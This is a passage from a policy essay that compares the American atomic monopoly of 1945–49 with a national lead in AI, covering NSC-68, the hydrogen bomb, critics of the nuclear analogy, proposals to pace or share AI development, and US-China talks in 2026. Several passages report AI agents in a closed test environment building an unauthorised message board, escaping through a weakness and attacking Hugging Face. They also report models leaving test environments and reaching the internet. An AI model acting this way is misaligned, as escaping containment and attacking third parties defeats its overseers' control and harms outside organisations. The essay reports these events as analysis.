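Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, to advise him. They met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman interrupted to ask whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When the others said they could, he replied that there was no choice. That day he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. Two days later the British arrested Fuchs, which made the decision look even more urgent, and in March Truman ordered preparations for production.

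He was probably right that he could not have defended a refusal if the Soviets had then tested first. But while he asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, he did not ask whether they could be persuaded not to test it, or how much the United States would lose by waiting to find out.

On the same day, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the review, which became NSC-68. NSC-68 projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. It argued that as the American advantage shrank, a threat to answer any aggression with atomic bombs would become less believable, so the United States and its allies would also need much larger conventional forces. It called for more atomic weapons too, and rejected a promise never to use them first because it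 judged the West too weak without them.

NSC-68 left out the cost of its programme, which Nitze privately put at around $40 billion a year, about three times the existing defence budget. Truman received the paper in April 1950, which Battle gives as the date he approved it, but he asked for cost estimates and seemed in no hurry. He approved the programme in September, after North Korea invaded South Korea in June. NSC-68 had made the case for rearmament, but it took the Korean War to get it funded. The armed forces more than doubled in two years, and four more American divisions went to Europe.

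The arsenal grew even faster. The United States had 299 atomic bombs in 1950, 1,169 in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960, according to the Department of Energy. NRDC estimates that the Soviet Union had about 150 in 1954, somewhat fewer than Nitze's group had feared, and about 1,600 in 1960. The United States had far more weapons throughout the decade, but by its end the Soviet Union had enough to devastate the United States.

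### How long the second lead lasted

Teller's original design did not work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel. The United States tested this two-stage design in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, with an explosion equal to about 10 million tons of TNT. The device weighed more than 70 tons and needed a refrigeration plant, so no aircraft could have carried it.

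The length of the lead that followed depends on which milestone counts.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission explosion | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | American, by just over 4 years |
| First very large explosion using fusion | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | American, by 9 months |
| First two-stage explosion | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | American, by 3 years |
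| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | 21 May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | Soviet, by 6 months |

The Soviet device of August 1953 was a more limited design, in which fusion mainly helped a fission bomb burn more of its fuel. Still, it was about 25 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and an aircraft could have carried it. The last row understates the American lead, because the United States had some hydrogen bombs ready for its aircraft by 1954. Three years is the fairest estimate of that lead, which was shorter than the atomic one. The United States had chosen to build the hydrogen bomb to restore its advantage, but the Soviets had the same kind of weapon before the end of 1955.

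The United States had more reason to fear being second to build a hydrogen bomb than to hope it could stay first for long. But its fission arsenal would have protected it in the meantime, as the General Advisory Committee had said. In 1953 it had about ten times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. Trying Fermi and Rabi's offer for a year or two would have carried some risk, but much less than for a country without such an arsenal.

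### What the four years left behind

Several American arrangements from these years have lasted. The North Atlantic Treaty is still in force and now has 32 members. American forces have stayed in Europe, and the president alone still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A civilian agency still designs and builds them, although the armed forces took over custody. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

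The two governments' negotiations ended without any agreed limit. The General Assembly dissolved UNAEC in January 1952 and gave its work to a new commission, which also failed to reach an agreement. The first treaty to restrict testing came in 1963 and still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972, when each had well over a thousand of them.

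## Checking which parts of the comparison hold for AI

The atomic monopoly happened only once, and AI differs from the bomb in many ways. Anyone who uses it to advise a leader in AI needs a way to tell which of its lessons would apply to technologies other than the bomb.

### Using a single case

The American and Soviet governments negotiated over the monopoly once and failed. One failure cannot show that rivals will never agree to control a dangerous technology, because even a plan with a 90% chance of working fails one time in ten. Ord recommends reading the history of the bomb as a traveller's account of similar country, not as a map.

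Some lessons rest on more evidence than others. Five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war, so Ord can compare their projects and ask why only the American one finished in time. Forecasters also made more than a dozen predictions of the first Soviet test during the monopoly years, and most predicted too late a date. These predictions are not independent, though, since many of the forecasters relied on the same reports.

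Testing a lesson from the atomic monopoly means identifying the mechanism that produced the result and the conditions it needed, then checking whether those conditions hold for AI now. The lesson should carry over only if they do.

CIA analysts forecast the first Soviet bomb too late because they believed that the Soviets were short of uranium, and so rejected good evidence that they were building reactors. The mistake depended on the rival's secrecy and the analysts' reliance on a supposed shortage. Both conditions hold for an American analyst who expects a lack of chips to keep Chinese companies behind. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the shock in 2025 when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced strong models cheaply. The comparison gives a reason to distrust AI forecasts that rest on a shortage, but the figure of four years does not carry over, because it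 depended on how long the Soviets needed to find ore and build reactors.

A lesson is also more reliable if another case shows the same mechanism. The conflict between inspection and military security, for example, appeared in the arms talks of the 1930s and 1980s as well as those of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison for the Baruch Plan itself may be the proposals between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control.

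### The review of 43 works

Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "Atoms for Peace", then searched their reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly used nuclear history or theory. She left out those that did not examine a nuclear case closely, those that made no recommendations, and those that only proposed that existing law cover particular military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas.

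| Problem area | What the researchers study | A lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control | Physicists' efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or unclear success |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, arms races and the Space Race | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
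| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors may do better to count chips than to examine software |
| Safety rules within one country | The regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below limits set in advance |

Hatz mainly argues that the comparison is useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. Researchers can draw on existing theories of deterrence and stability, and can learn which policies failed, or worked for the bomb but would not work for AI. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international body.

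The claim is reasonable, but the way Hatz selected the 43 made contrary evidence unlikely. Her criteria excluded critics who rejected the comparison without analysing a nuclear case, or without recommending a policy. The review shows how researchers use nuclear history, but it doesn't show that their lessons are right. Hatz also notes that the literature has moved from the 1940s towards later inspection regimes and treaties, and that AI may change faster than researchers can find the best precedent for it.

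### Companies, customers and close rivals

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, so Baruch could offer them to the United Nations two months before Congress decided who would run them at home. Private companies build most advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. A president who wanted to offer China a limit on AI would first have to make American companies accept it. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) similarly argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

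*The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and may use their own AI to influence the public. It cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Truman faced pressure from generals and senators over the bomb, but no company was selling it to customers.

AI companies have customers and need the income. Gibbons contrasts this with what the Defense Department calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Groves could lock the bomb away, but an AI company has to let strangers use its product. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply with a little more training. A halt would also cost more than the halt in bomb production that the United States could have offered Stalin, because businesses would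 lose some of the AI they rely on. But rivals can try a released model, so they know more about the leader's strength than Stalin's diplomats could learn from a few B-29s in Britain.

The United States had one serious rival in the 1940s, while a leader in AI has several, some only months behind. Ord, cited by Hatz, argues that key ideas would leak and competitors would stay close even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. He therefore rejects any plan to leave most safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. A deal between two governments would also leave out companies elsewhere. Klyman and Piliero think the United States and China could still set the main terms, because they control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power used to build AI.

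### Aims, limits and inspection

Truman's rule on civilian custody worked because an atomic bomb has no aims of its own and stays in storage until somebody moves it. The Modern War Institute's article describes nuclear security as controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

An AI may not stay where its owner puts it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Gibbons describes how the agents set up an unauthorised message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They then escaped through a weakness in the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. A company could follow every rule about which employees may use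 a model and still lose control of it in this way.

Alignment also affects the plan to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI. The Modern War Institute's article suggests that feeding corrupted data to an advanced AI could damage the features that keep it aligned. An attacker trying to disable a rival's system might instead make it dangerous to everyone. The article suggests that governments might agree not to sabotage some systems for this reason, at least those connected to nuclear weapons. A raid on a Soviet reactor in 1948 could have started a war, but it could not have made the reactor act against both sides.

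Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities even after being attacked, more bombs add little. The Soviets therefore did not have to match the much larger American arsenal to deter an attack, which made the end of the monopoly easier for both sides to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off in the same way. If there is none, a country that stayed slightly behind might remain vulnerable however good its AI became. The end of the American monopoly in 1949 is therefore a poor reason to expect that a leader in AI could safely give up its lead.

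Nobody knows whether AI has such a limit. The Modern War Institute's article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. In his view, a country's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than inventing them. If he is right, a few months' lead in the best model might bring little military advantage at first.

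AI is also harder to inspect. Klyman and Piliero say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI could help a scientist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are wrong about reprocessing, since France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for its power stations. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had the same trouble telling peaceful work from bomb-making, so on this point the situation in 1946 is a better match for AI than the later regime that Klyman and Piliero have in mind.

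*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", because companies can train models covertly and anyone can copy a model's weights instantly. It is right about copying, but large training runs are harder to hide because they need many chips and a great deal of power in one place. In a study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker concludes that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than the nuclear verification governments have already managed, if inspectors focus on hardware and researchers prepare the methods early. Other researchers in her review warn that chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel. *The Closing Window* treats the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, as some precedent for intrusive checks on AI, but says major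 powers may refuse to open sensitive sites.

### Whether an AI lead can be defensive

The United States could threaten to retaliate with atomic bombs, but it could not use them to stop a bomb on its way to New York. A leader in AI might be able to do more, by repairing software before anyone attacks it, detecting attacks as they begin, or helping to check that rivals are keeping an agreement.

The best evidence concerns software. Gibbons reports that Anthropic first gave its model Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group so that trusted organisations could repair weaknesses in their systems. The company evidently believed that the model could find important weaknesses and that an immediate wide release would help attackers. The limited release is evidence of what the model could do, but it does not show how much safer the repairs made anyone.

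Finding a weakness in software takes a defender the same work as an attacker, but the defender then has to get the repair installed everywhere, while the attacker needs only one system that still lacks it. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where to look. Suppose a leader's AI finds a weakness, the software's makers publish a repair, and half of the remaining users install it each month. After three months one system in eight is still open to attack, and after six months about one in 64. If half the users instead take six months to install the repair, 71 per cent are still exposed after three months. These rates are invented, but they show why a lead of a few months could protect companies that update quickly and do little for a hospital or water utility that does not.

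The evidence for the other two uses is weaker. According to the Modern War Institute's article, AI might improve early warning of an attack but is likely to help forces hide as well as find them. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that imitate real equipment on radar and thermal sensors. AI could make these decoys cheaper and better, so any lead in detection might be short and hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a meeting where experts identified areas in which AI tools might help reduce nuclear risks, but this is expert opinion, not a test of a system that detects attacks or verifies treaties.

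The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the idea of a defensive lead. The agents found and used a real weakness, as a defender would want an AI to do, but nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. As long as this happens, a company that sends its strongest AI into a hospital's network to make repairs is asking the hospital to accept a new risk to remove an existing one.

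Even a trustworthy AI could make a rival feel less safe. Using it to track the rival's submarines weakens the rival's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas using it to repair the leading country's own power grid does not. The Modern War Institute's article suggests that nuclear powers worried about better American missile defences might automate more of their retaliation.

A leader could make its intentions clearer by sharing its defences. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code, with the Soviet Union, and they support looking for something similar in AI. Hatz reports Ding's warning that sharing complicated safety technology requires close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. Software fixes would be easier to share than an alignment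 method, which might also help the rival build a stronger model.

An AI lead can therefore be defensive for some tasks, provided the AI is aligned and the people it protects have time to act. In 2026, there is stronger evidence that AI can find weaknesses than that its owners can always control how it uses them.

### The critics' case

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the comparison goes wrong in three ways. First, nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses across the economy and is not itself a weapon. Second, governments can restrict access to enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Chips come closest, and Horowitz and Kahn concede that a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate their design and manufacture. But smugglers already get advanced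 chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Third, even a single crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Export controls on AI can delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it. If freely available models are nearly as good as the best ones for most purposes, controlling the best ones achieves even less. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

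Klyman and Piliero think governments cannot contain the technology, so they would limit how states behave. They cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts how warships behave near each other but not what ships either side may build. Under a similar agreement, states might notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

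The American essay translated by Minval Politika objects that the nuclear order was less successful than its admirers think. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their bomb programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. The world also came close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The system's success may have depended on luck, which a similar system for AI could not count on.

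*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's CISAC, adds that treating AI like an immediate nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

### What the replies can answer

Much of this criticism concerns the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments created after the monopoly ended. It shows that an "IAEA for AI" might fail, but it doesn't rule out learning from the mistakes of 1945 to 1949. Hatz's point about failed policies also applies to the critics' own examples.

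The argument about scarce ingredients is weaker for the 1940s than it looks, because Groves hoped to protect the American lead by controlling uranium ore and failed. Chips are more like the plants that turned ore into bomb material than like the ore itself, since few companies can make the best ones and a determined rival may learn how. The critics may be right that controls on chips will not last, but that would be another similarity between AI and the atomic monopoly.

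Horowitz and Kahn's claim that having the bomb is a yes-or-no matter also fits the monopoly badly. The American stockpile grew between 1946 and 1949, which changed what the United States could do in a war, and the Soviet Union could do little with its first device. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb as they describe it. AI short of superintelligence gains value gradually, so the early years of the monopoly are a better guide to it than the later nuclear standoff.

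The critics' own precedents need the same check as the atomic monopoly. Klyman and Piliero do not show that China and the United States kept their 2015 promise, and promises about behaviour will not stop an AI that acts against its owner's wishes. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests a way to avoid inspections, which the negotiators of 1946 could not agree on, since neither navy had to open its shipyards. A rule about reporting dangerous incidents could help in the same way, although it would reveal little about what a rival was building.

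The replies do not answer one objection. Truman's officials designed their plans after Hiroshima, when the public already knew the bomb was dangerous. According to the essay that Minval Politika translated, AI has had no comparable event. The escapes from test environments alarmed Washington, but they have caused no large-scale damage and mean little to most people, so they are unlikely on their own to create lasting pressure for oversight. A government that leads in AI may therefore lack the political support that Truman's plan had in its first months, even if it learns everything else from his example.

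## Choosing how to use a lead in aligned AI

Truman's government never settled what its monopoly was for. It offered to give up the bomb, relied on it to protect Europe and hoped it would help in negotiations, sometimes all in the same year. Writers on AI have proposed clearer plans for a leader that can trust its AI. The leader could try to dominate its rivals, join with allies and share the benefits conditionally, slow down and spend the time on safety and defence, or let its rivals catch up.

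### A single national project

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the plan for dominance, which they call the Monopoly Strategy. Its best-known version comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has suggested a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the government using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence before anyone else.

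The plan depends on using AI to do AI research. Suppose that one AI works at 100 times the speed of a human researcher and the project runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A leader that reached this point six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival could begin to speed up, so a short lead might become decisive.

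The United States would make its rival no offer, and the rival would have to accept American terms once superintelligence existed. The plan works only if the rival fails to stop the project and its developers keep control of AI that designs its own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that either condition would hold. Satellites could easily find the compound, many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would have strong reasons to attack before the project succeeded.

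Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a project running at full speed to lose control of its AI. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more if the alternative was falling behind. Before the Trinity test, by contrast, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Starting with aligned AI would reduce the danger of losing control but not remove it, because a trustworthy AI might still design an untrustworthy successor.

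### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a different plan, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its advantage to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that so many countries would join that even the coalition's adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

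In January 2026, Amodei still wanted to restrict China's access to chips. He argued that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that there was no reason to help its AI industry during the critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he became more worried about speed, and in September he called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He thought a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

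His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, as some banks do for government supervisors. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way.
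- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models. The United States would therefore be inviting China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in the technology. Soviet newspapers made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

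American critics have other objections. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves, but asks how a small advantage in the best model would become military power, and how China would react. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei also wants laws, so they disagree mainly about who should be trusted to write them.

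The coalition plan works only if the lead is large enough to make the coalition's offer attractive. Pacing also requires the leader to stay ahead while it slows down, a condition Amodei accepts.

### Spending the lead on safety and defence

A leader could also take advantage of its lead to hold back its next model and use its present one to study alignment, test safeguards and repair software. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks such a delay would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous AI might behave.

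Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws based on five principles, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimated the effect with the model his organisation, the AI Futures Project, uses to forecast AI progress. If the waiting period began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept it up. These estimates are the middle values of wide ranges.

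Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

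The rival gets nothing under Plan B, although the leader could share software repairs without giving up much. The plan assumes that the leader can tell how close its rival is and will stop in time. The AI Futures Project doubts that the leader will stop in time, since it does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone.

### Letting rivals catch up

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A, the scenario at the centre of *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. The project expects that without the agreement, companies would completely automate AI research in 2030 and superintelligence would arrive the same year. Instead, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research is public, so everyone can see what the others are doing, and each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power if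 the other cheats.

This is the most generous offer of the four, because the rival gets equality and has less reason to fear a sudden attack. The leader gives up its chance of dominance in return for time and an end to its rival's secret research. The plan requires both governments to agree before it is too late, detect secret projects, and keep the agreement for more than a decade.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the plan partly as a minimum standard, so that readers can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good. That is a useful test, but it doesn't make Plan A likely to work. The plan is a recommendation, and even in its own scenario governments carry it out imperfectly and only just in time.

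One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a* objects that publishing all research is almost the opposite of protecting it from hackers, and can't be undone. The scenario also allows the world's stock of chips to grow during the delay. If the agreement collapsed in 2036, each country would have far more computing power for a race than it had in 2029, and would know its rivals' methods.

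### Testing the plans on the American record

#### Whether the lead lasts long enough

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed estimate of the American lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

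Much of China's progress in AI depends on following closely behind American companies. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and can buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

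These figures suggest that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than one might expect. A factor of 16 in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds just over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their 13-month lead. If they held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also have nothing new to copy during that time. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably stay ahead.

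The argument is plausible but rests on little evidence about distillation, and a rival that has already copied enough data may keep improving without more. The leads measured so far, of seven or nine months, are also shorter than the "year or two" that Amodei wants and far shorter than the time Lifland thinks is needed to solve alignment. A lead this short leaves time for a limited slowdown but, if Lifland is right, not for solving alignment.

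American officials in 1946 had more than three years left in their atomic monopoly and thought they had much longer. They could negotiate slowly, but the monopoly still ended before they reached an agreement.

#### Whether the offer leaves the rival worse off if talks fail

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium at the start and received its main reward at the end. The coalition plan avoids this mistake, because a country that rejects the benefits has not given anything away. But the restrictions on chips continue whether or not the talks go well, so the rival gains little by negotiating.

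Plan A does better, since both countries open their research at the same time. But the leader knows more, so it would lose more if the agreement failed early. American senators would have found that hard to accept in 1946, and probably would today. The national project fails this test completely because it makes no offer.

#### Whether the capability is ready

When Baruch spoke, the United States had about nine bombs, all unassembled. A leader in AI might be similarly unprepared if it had the best model but too few chips to run it widely, no permission to use it on other people's networks, or no good evidence that it was aligned. The national project is furthest from ready because it relies on a superintelligence that does not exist. The coalition would need working weapons and useful products to offer. A leader that spends its time on alignment research needs much less, which is an advantage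 if the lead may be short.

#### Who at home could misuse it

The AI Futures Project expects that if a company aligned its superintelligence, a tiny group, or even one person, might control all the world's superintelligent AI for some months. Alignment would make this concentration of power more dangerous in one respect, because the AI would carry out its owner's bad instructions as reliably as good ones.

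Truman kept the bombs with one agency and the bombers with another. The national project would put both the AI and the decision to use it under the same government, with no obvious equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission. A coalition might do better if its members could refuse one another. Amodei recognised in January that democracies could abuse powerful AI too, and according to SiliconANGLE he wants laws to protect civil liberties. His embedded evaluators could report abuse, but that would help only if someone had the power to stop it. Plan A spreads the technology most widely, which protects against any one actor seizing power but lets more people misuse it.

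### An offer in month one or month five

An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of an offer can matter. A leader has AI it can trust, and its rival knows this and will match it after six months. Until then, the rival thinks there is a 4 per cent chance each month that the leader will use its AI to attack, perhaps by disabling the rival's weapons. The rival would lose 100 points in such an attack.

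The leader offers to share the benefits of its AI and stop seeking an advantage if the rival accepts inspection and limits on its own AI. The rival rates these terms as a net loss of 10 points. Negotiating and setting up inspection takes four months.

If the rival refuses at the end of month one, it faces five more months of danger. Its chance of getting through them safely is 0.96⁵, or 81.5 per cent, so its expected loss is 18.5 points. If it refuses at the end of month five, it faces only one more month, and its expected loss is 4 points.

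The rival's decision also depends on how soon the danger it faces decreases. If the leader changes nothing until inspection works, an early agreement still leaves the rival with four dangerous months. If the leader instead stops all work against the rival's networks and weapons as soon as talks begin, and lets outside evaluators confirm it, the rival's estimate of the danger drops to 1 per cent a month.

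| | Offer at the end of month one | Offer at the end of month five |
|---|---|---|
| Months of lead remaining | 5 | 1 |
| When inspection would work | One month before the rival catches up | Three months after |
| Rival's expected loss if it refuses | 18.5 points | 4 points |
| Expected loss if it accepts and the leader waits for inspection | 25.1 points | 14 points |
| Expected loss if it accepts and the leader holds back at once | 13.9 points | 11 points |

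The rival accepts only if the offer comes in month one and the leader holds back immediately. In month five, the leader would have to add benefits worth more than 7 points to get the same agreement. The rival also rejects an early offer that, like Baruch's, delays all the leader's concessions until inspection works.

The leader can easily misjudge how long its lead will last. Suppose the lead will last six months, but in month five the leader believes it will last twelve. It will think that the rival faces seven more months of danger, worth 24.9 points, and expect the rival to accept an agreement. The rival, which knows its own progress, will refuse. The leader may then conclude that the rival never wanted an agreement, when it refused because the offer came too late.

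The order of disclosure matters most in an early offer. Suppose the rival must first reveal the location of its data centres, which doubles the monthly danger to 8 per cent, and the talks fail after two months. The rival's expected loss over the remaining three months of the lead is then 22.1 points, compared with 11.5 if it had disclosed nothing. A rival that expects this will refuse to disclose first, as Stalin's government did.

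The result depends on the rival being frightened. If it estimated the danger at less than about 2.7 per cent a month, it would refuse even the best offer in the table, and the leader would have to attract it with benefits instead. The example also leaves out the possibility that a frightened rival will turn to sabotage, as supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect. The risk of sabotage would give the leader another reason to make its offer early.

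### American and Chinese talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade negotiations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Later that month Xi Jinping visited the White House, and the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes its subject as the risks and benefits of AI. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

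Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use their dialogue to share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. These steps are modest, but they don't require either country to show the other where its data centres are or what its models can do.

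Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

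The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement has no published definition of a major military action and no means of checking compliance. Less than two months earlier, the American defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

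The competition continued throughout. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, remained the best that China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The timing recalls the American bomb tests at Bikini during the UNAEC talks, although export limits are less threatening than bomb tests.

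Bessent described the American lead as defensive, arguing that the best protection against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which makes the lead sound decisive. China has heard both descriptions from the same government and has no good way to tell which one guides American policy.

The campaigner Guerreschi wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty modelled on the Baruch Plan, and thinks its prospects depend mainly on whether anyone can persuade Trump. By early December the two governments had announced talks, a warning channel and a spoken promise about military decisions. None of these limits how fast either country develops AI, so the most ambitious plans still lack the partner they need.

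### Ways to lose the lead

A leader could lose its advantage in five main ways. For each, the table gives a warning sign that would appear early enough for the leader to act.

| How the leader loses its advantage | Early sign | Example from the atomic monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals or copies its AI | The rival's model improves more than its chips and research can explain, or its accounts send unusual numbers of questions | Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb |
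| The rival converges by its own efforts | The gap keeps shrinking after the leader cuts off copying | Soviet physicists did their own theoretical work during the war |
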